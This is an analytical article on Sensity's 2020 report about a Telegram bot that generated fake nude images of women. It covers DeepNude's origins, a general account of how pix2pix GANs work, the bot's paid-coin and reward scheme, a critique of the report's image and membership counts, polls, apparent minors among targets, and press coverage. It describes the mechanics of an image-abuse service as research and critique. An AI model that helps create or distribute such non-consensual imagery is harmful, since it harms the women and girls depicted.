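# Sensity's 2020 report on a Telegram bot that made fake nude images of women

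## The bot and the software behind it

Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse*, released on 20 October 2020, is a short report about a bot, or automated account, on the messaging app Telegram that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Fake nudes are a kind of deepfake, which is an image, video or recording of a real person made or altered with deep learning. In deep learning, software learns a task from many examples. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared 104,852 of the bot's images.

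Henry Ajder, Giorgio Patrini and Francesco Cavalli wrote the report. Patrini was also Sensity's chief executive. The company, based in Amsterdam and formerly called Deeptrace, sells tools for detecting and monitoring deepfakes, so it had both unusual experience of the problem it was measuring and a commercial interest in it. The report omits the name of the bot's account and other identifying details to protect the women in the pictures and to avoid sending the bot new customers.

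A Telegram bot is an account that users message as they would a friend. A program on the operator's own servers answers them. This bot was linked to several Telegram channels, which are feeds that members subscribe to.

### DeepNude

The bot had a well-known predecessor in DeepNude, a desktop program for Windows and Linux that an anonymous programmer launched on 23 June 2019. It produced a fake nude of a woman from a single photo in about 30 seconds. The free version put a large watermark across the result, while a $50 version replaced the watermark with a small stamp reading "FAKE". Three days after the launch, *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (Cole, 2019), published on Vice's technology site Motherboard, brought the program to wide attention, and the resulting traffic crashed DeepNude's website.

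The creators withdrew the program almost at once. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reproduced a statement in which they wrote that they had "greatly underestimated" demand and that, with 500,000 users, the probability of misuse was too high. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, welcomed the closure but rejected their reasoning. She argued that the program had no innocent use, because its purpose was to make sexual images of women. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group she led that campaigns against non-consensual pornography, also warned that copies were already in circulation.

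In a short box on this history, Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli write that DeepNude had over 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads before it went offline on 28 June. These numbers are less reliable than they look, because they come from an advertisement through which DeepNude's creators were trying to sell the business. The company's previous study, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), used the advertisement as its source for 545,162 visits and 95,464 "active users" in June. The 2020 report changed visits to visitors and active users to downloads. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a survey of the technologies behind such images, still gives the second figure as active users. Nobody outside the business appears to have checked that figure, and the sellers had an incentive to report a large audience.

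According to the 2020 report, the creators sold the DeepNude licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 on 19 July 2019. By then the licence gave little control over the software, because other programmers had reverse engineered it (worked out from the finished program how to rebuild it) and were sharing their own versions. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) is dated 9 July, so free copies of the code existed before the sale and GitHub, a large hosting site, was already trying to remove them.

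The Telegram bot launched on 11 July, two days after the Slashdot item and eight days before the sale, so whoever built it did not need to buy the licence and could hardly have been relying on it at launch. A circulating copy is the simpler explanation. Ajder and colleagues prefer it, writing that an open-source version of DeepNude "likely" provided the bot's core function, but they publish no comparison of code or output that would settle the point. Both tools worked only on images of women, which fits a common origin, but any software trained only on pictures of women would have the same limit. The Verge's *Deepfake bots on Telegram* (2020) dropped the qualification and named DeepNude as the software in use, which goes further than the published evidence supports.

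### How the software makes an image

DeepNude's creator told Vice that he had built the program on pix2pix, a general-purpose method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) described the method in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. They observed that many tasks in computer graphics amount to translating one picture into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph, a line drawing into a photograph of the object, or a daytime scene into the same scene at night. They proposed that one method could learn all of these tasks from pairs of input and output pictures. The creator said the day-to-night translation gave him the idea for DeepNude.

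Pix2pix is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator takes an input picture and produces an output picture. The discriminator receives the input paired with either the true output from the training examples or the generator's attempt, and classifies the pair as real or fake. The training procedure adjusts the generator when the discriminator is right, so that its next attempt is harder to identify as fake, and adjusts the discriminator when it is wrong. Over many rounds, both networks improve and the generator's pictures look more like real ones.

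The generator is also penalised for every pixel that differs from the true output. Isola and colleagues tested what this penalty and the contest between the networks each contribute, using street scenes and similar material. With the penalty alone, the pictures were blurry, because a blur is roughly the average of all the plausible answers and so is never very far from the right one. With the contest alone, the pictures were sharp but contained odd artefacts. Combining the two reduced the artefacts and kept the pictures sharp. In another test, they hid the input from the discriminator. The generator then produced nearly the same picture whatever input it received, because its output only had to look realistic. A working system therefore has to learn both what a believable picture looks like and which believable picture matches a particular input.

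A photograph of a clothed woman does not record the body under her clothes, so the generator invents one based on the bodies of other women in its training pictures. When Vice's reporters gave DeepNude a photograph of a man, the program added female genitals, the only kind it could generate. The phrase "stripped image", which the 2020 report uses in quotation marks, is misleading if taken literally, because the software does not reveal the woman's actual body.

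The result can still be harmful. Danielle Citron, a law professor who studies sexual privacy, told Vice that although the body in the picture is not the victim's own, other people "think that they are seeing you naked". Katelyn Bowden, who founded a campaign group against revenge porn, pointed out that with this software, a woman could become a victim even if she had never taken a nude photo that someone else could leak.

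Training the software is laborious, but a developer has to do it only once. Ajder and colleagues explain that the software can then process photographs of people who weren't in its training data, without being adjusted for each new target. Patrini told BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* that a single Facebook profile photo was enough, and he thought this was a large part of why the bot's users could target private individuals.

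GANs of this size are now old technology. Ding and colleagues describe the move during the 2020s to much larger general-purpose image models. These models produce more realistic images, and other developers have adapted them to make fake nudes.

### What the bot changed

Most of the deepfakes that researchers counted in 2019 were face-swap videos, in which software lays one person's face over another's in existing footage, rather than fake nude images like the bot's. Sensity's 2019 study found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. Every subject in the pornographic videos that Ajder and colleagues analysed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment, mostly as actresses or musicians.

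Famous people were practical targets for face-swapping because it needed many pictures of the same face, and thousands of theirs were online. One commercial service in the 2019 study asked customers for 250 photos of the target and took two days to produce a video. People who made their own videos generally needed some programming skill and a powerful graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Most ordinary computers of the time didn't have one that was powerful enough.

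The 99% figure probably overstates the pattern, however. The researchers took targets' names from video titles and looked up their professions in Wikidata, an open database that covers notable people, so a woman with no entry there would have had no profession to count. Still, the obstacle that face-swapping presented was real, and later figures reflect its disappearance. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study of AI-made sexual imagery on one large forum, finds that non-celebrities are 60.26% of the targets in video.

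DeepNude had already removed the need for many pictures, but it still had to run on the user's own computer, and after the official website closed, only unofficial copies were left. Patrini told The Verge that getting one of those to work took a programmer with some understanding of computer vision, as well as powerful hardware. The bot's users needed neither, because the operator's servers did the processing. A user opened a chat on a phone or in a web browser and sent a photo. According to MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020), a fake nude came back in the same chat within minutes, ready to save or to forward to someone else on Telegram.

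The bot's novelty was that people could use the image software inside Telegram. If the link to DeepNude is right, the software was a version of a program released eighteen days before the bot. Patrini told BuzzFeed News that the technology was becoming a commodity that customers could use without skill or special equipment. He added that his company had not previously found a tool of this kind embedded in Telegram itself.

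Central processing also means that either the operator or Telegram can shut the bot down for all its users, at least until the operator opens another. The bot needs the operator's servers to run and Telegram's permission to stay on the platform. DeepNude, by contrast, kept working for everyone who already had it after its creators gave up, as the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* noted at the time.

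### Prices, rewards and advertising

Anyone could use the bot for free, but free images carried a watermark and free users waited in a queue. "Premium coins" removed the watermark and let the buyer skip the queue. The base price was 12 coins for 100 roubles, then about $1.50, with a discount on larger purchases. The Verge reported a different tariff, a "beginner rate" of 100 roubles for 100 images without watermarks over seven days, and said that some free images showed only partial nudity until the user paid. Neither source gives the number of coins that an image cost, so it is hard to tell whether the price had changed or the reporters were looking at another of the several bots they mention. Either way, a first payment was a small fraction of the $50 that DeepNude had charged. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities around such tools, still lists Telegram bots with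 paid credits among the standard ways of selling them.

Users could also earn rewards. BuzzFeed News reported payments for bringing in new customers. In the channels for sharing images, members could post their fake nudes and judge one another's, and the more likes an image received, the more tokens its maker got to spend on premium features. Patrini told MIT Technology Review that this was like playing a game. The scheme cost the operator very little and gave users a reason to publish images they might otherwise have kept private. Any count based on the public channels therefore reflects what users had an incentive to post.

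The bot had seven attached channels. The largest, which Ajder and colleagues call the central hub, hosted the bot, and the others were for conversation, technical support and sharing images.

Much of the bot's advertising was on VK, the largest Russian social network. The bot had a page there with links to it and its channels, and screenshots showing how easy it was to use. Several VK accounts also posted adverts for it. In January 2020, the operator's central hub carried a poll on how users had found the bot. Ajder and colleagues took the answers as evidence that VK had brought in a significant share of users, and that cross-promotion on other Telegram channels had also contributed.

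Sensity also found more than 380 pages on VK that made and shared explicit deepfakes. Many claimed to offer their own automated bots, most of which had identical interfaces and payment schemes and, unlike the Telegram bot, no free access. A single operator may have run them under many names, or one developer may have sold a ready-made package to many operators, but Sensity does not say which. The count of 104,852 images covers only channels attached to the Telegram bot, so it excludes images these other bots produced.

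## Counting images and members in public channels

Users communicated with the bot in private chats, which Sensity's researchers could not see. The researchers instead counted the fake nudes visible in the bot's public channels, and the members of each channel, up to the end of July 2020.

### From images to women

The 104,852 images came from the two most active channels, both dedicated to sharing fake nudes. In the body of the report, Ajder and colleagues describe this figure as a count of photos and use it to estimate how many people the bot's users had targeted. In the executive summary, they write that "approximately 104,852 women" have been targeted. The two statements agree only if every image showed a different woman, and the researchers offer no evidence of this.

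Ajder and colleagues don't explain how they counted, so it is unclear whether they removed duplicate pictures. They may also have missed posts that a channel's administrators had already deleted. They could not have counted the women by name because, as MIT Technology Review reported, they identified only a small handful. Face-matching software could in principle have grouped the pictures by person, but they don't mention using it.

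The images could easily include repeats, since a user could submit several photos of one woman and many users could pick the same celebrity. *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the bot also sent out a gallery of new images every day through an associated channel. An image that a user had already posted might therefore have appeared twice. At an average of two images per woman, 104,852 images would show 52,426 women, and at an average of three, about 35,000.

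Unshared images push the estimate up. A woman whose picture never left a private chat is missing from the count. Ajder and colleagues conclude that the actual number of targets is "likely much higher". Whether they are right depends on two unknown quantities: the share of the bot's images that reached the two channels (*s*) and the average number of images the bot made of each woman (*r*). The number of women is then

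104,852 ÷ (*s* × *r*)

If users published half of the images they made, and made two of each woman, the two corrections cancel and the estimate is still 104,852 women. If they instead published a tenth, the estimate rises to 524,260. A figure above 104,852 is plausible because someone who wants a fake nude of an acquaintance has little need to publish it, although the rewards for popular posts gave users a reason to do so. But this is a judgement about private behaviour, and the public channels contain no data on that.

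### The chart of the "image collections" channel

Ajder and colleagues published monthly data for only one of the two channels, which they call "image collections". Their chart gives one image upload count per month from October 2019 to July 2020, but they do not say whether each count covers that month alone or everything in the channel by then. The table below shows both possibilities.

| Month | Value on the chart | Total so far, if the values are monthly uploads | New images that month, if the values are running totals |
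|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 993 | 993 | 993 |
| November 2019 | 2,227 | 3,220 | 1,234 |
| December 2019 | 3,004 | 6,224 | 777 |
| January 2020 | 4,940 | 11,164 | 1,936 |
| February 2020 | 6,235 | 17,399 | 1,295 |
| March 2020 | 9,186 | 26,585 | 2,951 |
| April 2020 | 14,942 | 41,527 | 5,756 |
| May 2020 | 18,561 | 60,088 | 3,619 |
| June 2020 | 21,269 | 81,357 | 2,708 |
| July 2020 | 24,168 | 105,525 | 2,899 |

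If the values are monthly uploads, this one channel received 105,525 images, 673 more than the published total for both channels. Deleted posts, or counts made on different days, could explain that small difference. The bigger problem is that this interpretation leaves almost no images for the other channel, even though it was one of the two most active. The Conversation's *Can the law stop internet bots from undressing you* placed all 104,852 images in "image collections". That fits the monthly interpretation of the chart but contradicts the report's text, which spreads the images across two channels.

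If the values are running totals, "image collections" held 24,168 images at the end of July and the other channel must have held the remaining 80,684. The chart supports this interpretation because its values rise every month, as a running total does unless someone deletes posts, whereas monthly uploads would normally fall sometimes. The report's other chart, of membership in the central hub, also shows running totals. But it would be odd for the researchers to chart the smaller channel and leave out the one with three-quarters of the images. Some sources also give about 24,000 as an estimate for all the bot's image-sharing channels together, which is wrong under either interpretation because the chart covers only one channel.

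The sum of the ten values is within 0.7% of the published total, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the values are monthly uploads and the other channel mostly repeated the same pictures. Or someone may have added up ten running totals by mistake, which would count each image from October 2019 ten times and make the sum more than four times the channel's true size. Nothing in the report shows that this happened. Sensity did not publish the data for the second channel, which would probably show which explanation is right.

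### The claim of 198% growth

According to the executive summary, the number of publicly shared images grew by 198% in the last three months, meaning it almost tripled between the end of April and the end of July. Ajder and colleagues give no formula for this figure, and it does not match their chart. The plotted value rises from 14,942 in April to 24,168 in July, an increase of 62%. If the values are monthly uploads, the cumulative total rises from 41,527 to 105,525, an increase of 154%.

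Faster growth in the second channel could make up the difference. The combined total would have to have been about 35,200 at the end of April to reach 104,852 after growing by 198%. If the chart shows running totals, the second channel would have held about 20,200 of those images and then quadrupled in size in three months. This is possible, but outsiders cannot check whether it happened.

The plotted value rises 198% from February to May 2020, from 6,235 to 18,561, which matches the reported growth rate. The researchers may have calculated the percentage for an earlier draft and not updated it when they added June and July. The match may also be a coincidence, since the value roughly tripled from December to March and again from January to April.

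The chart doesn't show whether public sharing was speeding up or slowing down by July, because its values could be monthly uploads or running totals. If they are monthly uploads, people posted more images every month until the count ended. If they are running totals, new posts peaked at 5,756 in April and had fallen by about half by July. Membership of the central hub grew by only 14% between April and July, from 39,900 to 45,615. If the number of images did triple in those months, most of the increase must have come from existing members posting more or from people outside the hub.

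### Members and users

The report contains three membership figures. The central hub had 45,615 members at the end of July 2020. The seven channels together had 103,585, but Ajder and colleagues acknowledge that this counts people once for each channel they had joined. In the executive summary they give "approximately 101,080 members" for the bot and its channels, without explaining why this is 2,505 lower. It might be an older count. It is unlikely to be the total with duplicates removed, because the researchers do not claim to have removed any, and so small a difference would mean that hardly anyone in the hub had joined a second channel.

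Between 45,615 and 103,585 accounts belonged to the bot's channels. The lower number would be correct if everyone in the other six channels was also in the hub, and the higher if no account had joined more than one channel. The most widely repeated figure, "more than 100,000 members", is therefore close to the top of the possible range.

The member count also doesn't measure how many people used the bot. A member could look at other people's images without ever sending the bot a photo, and some members were presumably journalists or researchers. Someone who used the bot and then left the channels would no longer be counted. The hub had passed 36,000 members during the winter and was growing slowly by the spring of 2020, adding around 2,000 a month.

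### How the numbers changed in the press

Most news outlets repeated the executive summary and gave the figure as a number of women. MIT Technology Review reported "at least 100,000", and the BBC's *Fake naked photos of thousands of women shared online* reported more than 100,000. The Verge was more careful, giving the figure as a number of images and pointing out that the total would be much higher with unshared images and those made after July.

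Other outlets changed the period or the number of women. The Star's *A deepfake bot generated ‘nude’ pictures of over 100,000 women* (2020) said users targeted 104,852 women in July alone, although July was only when the count ended. Input's *Telegram still hasn't taken action against that deepfake nude bot* reported the 198% rise in shared images over three months as a rise of almost 200% in "use of the bot" in one month. *Disturbing deepfake tool on popular messaging app Telegram is forging NUDE images* (2024), a reposted tabloid story, described more than 100,000 images of 10,000 women and girls. Sensity published no such ratio of ten images per woman, and most likely someone dropped a zero.

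The largest figure does not appear in the original report. BuzzFeed News reported that people had uploaded photos of more than 680,000 women to the bot, and attributed the number to "tech researchers". According to Rappler's *Bot network on Telegram creates deepfake nudes from social media images* (2020), Sensity had come across a new website advertising the bot, and issued an update after publication saying that the number of targeted individuals might be "more than 680,000".

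According to InsideHook's summary of a CNET article from the same period, the bot's website advertised that over 100,000 people had used it to create 700,000 images. That figure is so close to 680,000 that both probably come from the same claim, which CNET may have rounded or read on a later day. If so, the 680,000 came from the bot's operator, who had an obvious reason to make the service look popular. Like DeepNude's visitor figures, it is a seller's number that no outsider has confirmed. It also seems to have started as a count of images and later been reported as a count of women, as happened with the 104,852.

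The claim is still of some use because an operator can see the private activity that Sensity couldn't. If the claim was accurate, about 15% of the bot's images had reached the two public channels. The number of women targeted would then be below 104,852 only if the bot had made more than six images of each woman on average. This gives some support to Sensity's view that the true number of targets was higher, but only if the advertisement can be trusted.

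Later accounts treated the two figures as if they were equally reliable. International Business Times combined them, reporting that 104,852 images were "derived from pictures of more than 680,000 women", which would mean an average of more than six women per image. New Zealand's Classification Office, which classifies films and other publications, cites both in consecutive paragraphs as numbers of women, without mentioning that one is a count of images in two channels and the other came from a later update.

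### Later counts of undressing bots

Sensity measured the activity around one bot, while later investigators searched Telegram for as many undressing bots as they could find. In October 2024 the technology magazine WIRED identified at least 50, which together had more than four million "monthly users", according to Deccan Herald's *Seven years on, the explicit deepfake business is still thriving on Telegram*. Two of the bots had over 400,000 each, and another fourteen had over 100,000 each. At least 25 Telegram channels supported the bots.

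Telegram displays a "monthly users" figure for a bot. This figure is better evidence than an operator's own advertising, and it measures use of the bot more directly than channel membership does. However, adding the figures for different bots counts a person who tried five bots in a month five times. The four million is therefore an upper limit on the number of different accounts, as is Sensity's 103,585.

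In January 2026 WIRED counted 39 bots with more than 1.4 million accounts, and in September 2026 the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar counted 36 bots. These figures and the earlier ones do not show a trend, because they measure different things. The 2020 figure of about 100,000 is the membership of channels around a single bot, while the 2024 figure of about 4 million is a month's use of fifty bots.

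The fall in the number of bots, from 50 to 39 to 36, is no easier to interpret. The count depends on the search terms, the languages, the time spent looking, and whether several accounts with the same operator count as one bot. A count taken shortly after Telegram removes bots can also miss the replacements that soon appear. Some customers may have moved to websites, which a search of Telegram does not cover.

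AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, analysed nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* reports that the word "bot" appeared 16,232 times and that undressing bots were among the services members most wanted. These findings are evidence of demand in communities that share intimate images without consent. They don't show how many users or victims there were, since one person may ask for a bot many times and another may use one without mentioning it.

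In 2020 the bot's operator claimed that a little over 100,000 people had used it in the roughly fifteen months since its launch. In 2024 each of the two largest bots that WIRED found had about four times as many users in a single month. This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, but the operator had good reason to exaggerate. If the true figure for 2020 was lower, the gap was even wider.

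## What polls and shared images showed about users and targets

To learn who was using the bot and whom they were targeting, Ajder and colleagues relied on three polls in the central hub and an inspection of the fake nudes that users had shared. The counts did not answer either question.

### The three polls

Two polls appeared in the hub on 23 July 2019, twelve days after the bot's launch, with answer options in English and Russian. More than 7,200 people answered the one about location, and 70% of them chose Russia or another former Soviet country. According to the Miami Herald's *Fake nude photos of thousands of real women are circulating online* (2020), 6% chose Spain and Latin America, about 3% chose the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and 8% chose "nowhere".

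In the other July poll, users said which women they were most "interested to undress". The top answer, with 63%, was "familiar girls, whom I know in real life", as worded in Ker (2020), *A deepfake bot on Telegram has been used to “strip naked” photos*. Celebrities got 16%.

Ajder and colleagues report that 70% of users wanted to target private individuals, but the leading answer received 63%, so they must have added votes for another option. The extra 7% probably chose an option about women on Instagram, since MIT Technology Review described most of the targets as women whom users knew in real life or had "found on Instagram". Telegram introduced polls with multiple answers only in January 2020, according to its post *Polls 2.0*, so each voter in July 2019 could choose only one answer. The remaining 14% must therefore have picked something other than private individuals or celebrities.

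The 63% is more reliable than the 70%, which, if this reconstruction is right, depends on treating women on Instagram as private individuals. Some would be, but others are influencers with large audiences, whom Ajder and colleagues exclude from that group when they discuss the shared images.

The third poll, on how users had found the bot, went up on 13 January 2020. Unlike the other two, it was only in Russian, so its results probably exaggerate VK's importance in bringing in users from elsewhere.

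### Who ran the polls

Ajder and colleagues write only that the polls appeared in the hub on these dates and were still open during their investigation, not that Sensity ran them. BuzzFeed News, however, attributed the poll on targets to Sensity, and Rappler reported that the company had conducted it "surreptitiously", which would mean that the researchers had covertly surveyed the bot's users. Gizmodo Australia's *A Telegram Bot Has Made Thousands of Deepfake Nudes of Women* mentions polls in the channels without crediting them to Sensity.

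The bot's operator, or someone the operator had appointed, almost certainly ran the polls. Telegram says that "only admins have the right to post" in a channel, so Sensity could not have posted a poll unless the operator had made it an administrator.

People use the word "channel" loosely. Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots*, distinguish channels, in which one party broadcasts to many, from groups, in which many people write to one another, but then call both "channels" in their analysis. If the hub was a group, an ordinary member might have been able to post a poll. The dates still make it less likely that Sensity posted the polls. Input reported that the company saw the bot's activity at the beginning of 2020, more than five months after the first two polls opened. The January poll fits that date better, but it was about which advertising had worked,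 a subject a business would naturally raise with its customers.

The bot's operator ran the polls as market research, so Sensity had no control over the questions, the answer options or who saw them.

### What the answers can show

The polls were voluntary, and most of the hub's members apparently did not answer them. The 7,200 answers on location equal about 16% of the hub's membership in July 2020. People who answer may differ from those who do not, and some voters may never have used the bot. All three polls were anonymous when they opened, because Telegram offered only anonymous polls until 23 January 2020. Anonymity makes it easier to admit to targeting an acquaintance, but also to answer as a joke, and it prevented Sensity from comparing people's answers with the images they made.

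The July polls probably gave too much weight to early users. The hub had 9,088 members at the first point after the launch on Sensity's chart, a fifth of its membership a year later. Someone who joined in 2020 would have had to scroll back months to find the polls, unless an administrator had pinned them. If the advertising on VK later brought in mostly Russian speakers, the share of users from the former Soviet Union could have risen well above 70% by the time Sensity published that figure.

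The poll on targets is also limited because it measured what users wanted to do rather than what they did. Ajder and colleagues correctly present the 70% as a share of users in the body of the report, but as a share of targets in the executive summary. These shares can be very different. Suppose that 70 users each make one image of a woman they know, while 16 users each make ten images of celebrities. Celebrities would then appear in 160 of the 230 images, or about 70%, although far more users had targeted someone they knew. BuzzFeed News departed further from the poll result by reporting that 70% of the publicly posted photos came from social media or private sources.

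### The shared images

The shared images are better evidence than the poll of what users did. Ajder and colleagues write that their analysis of the sharing channels "largely confirmed" the poll. Most of the original photos seemed to come from social media pages or private communication, and most of the women were private individuals. They also found a "significant number" of influencers, video game streamers, and celebrities from the entertainment industry.

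Sensity does not say how many of the 104,852 images it examined, how it chose them, or how it decided that a woman was a private individual. That decision is difficult because a researcher in Amsterdam might not recognise a popular Russian blogger, and would then count her as private. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the 2026 study of one large forum, illustrates the difficulty. An image classifier trained on a fixed set of famous faces was right about 68% of the time, and a newer system, in which one AI agent checked another's identifications, was right 88% of the time.

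Still, the inspection makes the poll more believable, because they have different weaknesses and both point to private individuals as the main targets. The channels also rewarded popular images, which should have favoured women members would recognise. Finding mostly unknown women there suggests that the private chats contained at least as high a proportion of them.

Ajder and colleagues identified targets from Argentina, Italy, Russia and the United States. The harm therefore reached well beyond the countries where most users lived, but four examples cannot show how the targets were distributed. They also don't show that users in Russia were choosing foreign women, since the location poll had voters from many parts of the world.

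### Images of apparent minors

Sensity's report said that a "limited number" of the shared images appeared to show underage girls. Patrini was more emphatic, telling MIT Technology Review that it was sometimes "quite obvious" that a target was underage. Sensity published no count and did not explain how its researchers judged age. The report's cautious wording is appropriate because people judging age from appearance can mistake young adults for minors and minors for adults.

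Ajder and colleagues infer from these images that some users were "primarily" using the bot to make and share sexual images of children, but this does not follow. To know a user's main purpose, they would need to see several images by the same person and find that most were of minors. They report no such analysis, and it may have been impossible, because posts in a Telegram channel normally carry the channel's name instead of the poster's.

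Such images could also have come from a user who mostly targeted adults but uploaded a photo of one girl, or from a teenager who targeted a classmate. Later evidence makes the second possibility realistic. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Some of the bot's users may well have been seeking child abuse material, but the published evidence establishes only that apparent minors were among the targets. That is serious whatever the users' main purpose was, and it suggests that the operator did not consistently block people who uploaded photos of minors, despite claiming to do so.

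### Shaming, extortion and the women's own accounts

Ajder and colleagues describe how someone could use a fake nude against the woman in it. The attacker takes a photo from her social media page, or one she has sent privately in a messaging or dating app, and runs it through the bot. He can then shame her by posting the result publicly or sending it to her relatives, friends and acquaintances, or he can threaten to publish it unless she pays him by a deadline. The researchers add that attackers could sell women's images and personal information on underground forums.

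Sensity documented no case of either scenario involving the bot. Patrini told The Verge that his researchers had seen no direct evidence of such uses but that the company believed they were happening. BuzzFeed News reported a weaker claim, that the team feared extortion was "fast approaching". The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that they were rare, because an extortionist would contact his victim in private messages and Sensity was looking at public channels. Patrini knew of influencers and YouTubers whose sponsors had received pornographic deepfakes of them, but he did not connect those images to this bot.

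Sensity could identify only a handful of the targeted women. It tried to contact them, but Patrini said that none replied, so the report contains no account from a target. The report says the women were "likely unaware", which is reasonable because the bot needed only a photo and did not notify the person in it, but none of the women had confirmed this.

Later interviews show that people do use such images in roughly the way the shaming scenario describes. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a 2025 study of perpetrators and victims, includes ten perpetrators who had all made and shared sexual deepfakes. They most often sent the images by direct message to the victim, to her friends or family, or to their own friends. One had also threatened to share an image. Because the ten were selected for having made and shared deepfakes, the study cannot show how often users of a bot go on to do this. Since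 direct messages are private, a study of public channels would miss much of the harm.

### Later research on who is targeted

Three later studies measured targets more systematically, each in a different place. Hawkins and colleagues examined downloadable image models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. They found 34,439 by searching one large hosting site for the tag "Celebrity", and looked up the occupations of the people depicted by the 100 most downloaded. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 41 days of activity in early 2026 on the forum it studied, including finished images and videos and users' requests for them. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok, a chatbot that people can ask for images in public threads on the social network X. From about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image, they identified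 about 1,500 with non-consensual sexualised images of real people.

| Evidence | What the researchers or operator counted | Private individuals or non-celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Hub poll, opened July 2019 | Users' stated intentions | 63% (women users knew), or 70% as Sensity grouped the answers |
| Hawkins and colleagues | The 100 most downloaded models | None identified |
| *From Celebrities to Anyone* | 24,105 images and videos | 55.8% |
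| *From Celebrities to Anyone* | 16,876 requests | 74.8% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Targets in about 1,500 conversations | 22.7% |

Much of the variation comes from the designs. A search for models tagged "Celebrity" will find mostly celebrities. Adapting a model also took at least about 20 photos of the same person, which favours famous targets, as face-swapping did. But one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

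On X, anyone can see the request and the account that made it, so a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague has good reason to go elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues also counted content creators separately from celebrities, with creators making up 25.1% of targets and celebrities 23.9%. The forum study classes influencers as celebrities only if they have more than 10,000 followers, so some of these creators would count as non-celebrities there.

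The forum is the closest match for the bot, because most users are anonymous and can ask for an image of anyone. Its figure for finished images is less certain than the decimal place implies. If the classifier's 12% error rate held across the whole collection and every error went in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be from about 44% to 68%. Among requests, non-celebrities would still be the majority after an error of that size. Requests are also more like the hub poll, since both record what users wanted. But a non-celebrity may not be someone the user knows, and the old poll is more direct evidence on that point than the new study.

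The bot could process only images of women. Later tools can also process images of men, but most targets are still women. Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of 2,083 deepfake models depicted women, judging by the names. Fontana and colleagues classed 80.9% of targets as feminine-presenting.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* contrasts its 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and attributes the shift partly to tools that need only one photo. Some of that earlier research covered a site that accepted only celebrities as targets, which would exaggerate the change. The hub poll also suggests that the shift happened earlier. In July 2019, years before the image models that dominate the forum existed, people with access to a single-photo tool already said they mainly wanted to use it on women they knew.

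## Reporters' tests and the response of platforms and authorities

News organisations in several countries reported Sensity's findings within days. The BBC, CNET, The Verge, WIRED and The Washington Post published stories, and IAPP's *AI service creating lewd 'deepfakes' on thousands of women* summarised the Post's article for privacy professionals. Most of this coverage repeated Sensity's counts and polls, but a few reporters added their own evidence.

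Some of the reporting used more recent data than Sensity's count, which ended in July. WIRED's *A Deepfake Porn Bot Is Being Used to Abuse Thousands of Women* (2020) reported that the bot's daily gallery had almost 25,000 subscribers in October, that a set of images often drew more than 3,000 views, and that a channel promoting the bot had over 50,000 subscribers. That channel may have been the central hub, which had 45,615 members at the end of July. If so, it was still growing at close to its early-summer pace. The Verge confirmed that many of the channels were still active.

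### How realistic the images were

Ajder and colleagues wrote that the bot could "photo-realistically" remove clothing from photos of women, but they published no test of this. The BBC tested the bot on several photos of people who had agreed to take part. None of the results was completely realistic, and one showed a woman with a belly button on her diaphragm.

The Verge thought most of the images were obviously fake, with smeared or pixellated flesh, although some could easily fool a viewer. WIRED thought some were "glitchy" but many could pass for genuine. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the Italian newspaper La Stampa told readers that anyone who saw one of the pictures would take it for real.

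These verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because the journalists were probably looking at different pictures. The BBC chose the photos it submitted and saw every result, including the failures. Anyone browsing the public channels saw images that users had chosen to post, and the system rewarded popular ones, so the typical result was probably worse than the images posted there. "Completely realistic" is also a stricter standard than "could pass for genuine".

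The BBC's test is the best evidence on typical quality, but it is limited. The article does not include the number of photos tested or whether the reporters paid for the better version. The reporters also knew that every picture was fake, which makes errors easier to spot. A proper test would ask people to tell the bot's images from real ones, and none of these outlets reported running one. On the evidence available, "photo-realistically" describes the bot's better results but overstates the quality of its ordinary ones.

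### The operator's defence

The BBC also obtained comments from the bot's administrator, known only as "P". He called the service "entertainment that does not carry violence" and said that the world contained wars and diseases. He argued that nobody would use the pictures for blackmail because they were too unrealistic. He said that users decided whether to share an image, and that his team looked at the shared photos and permanently blocked anyone who uploaded a picture of a minor. He also claimed that he would soon remove all the images.

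His account of the moderation weakens the rest of his defence. A team that reviewed the shared photos knew what the channels contained and could have removed the fake nudes of adults too. Users chose whether to share images, but the bot rewarded them for popular posts. Blocking a user comes too late to protect the girl in the photo, because the bot has already made the image and the user may have saved it.

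The BBC's results partly support P's claim about quality, but blackmail can work with an imperfect image if the victim fears what will happen when her family or employer sees it. She cannot know how closely they will look, and they may see it for only a few seconds on a phone, without the original photo for comparison. Even people who know that a picture is fake can use it to humiliate her.

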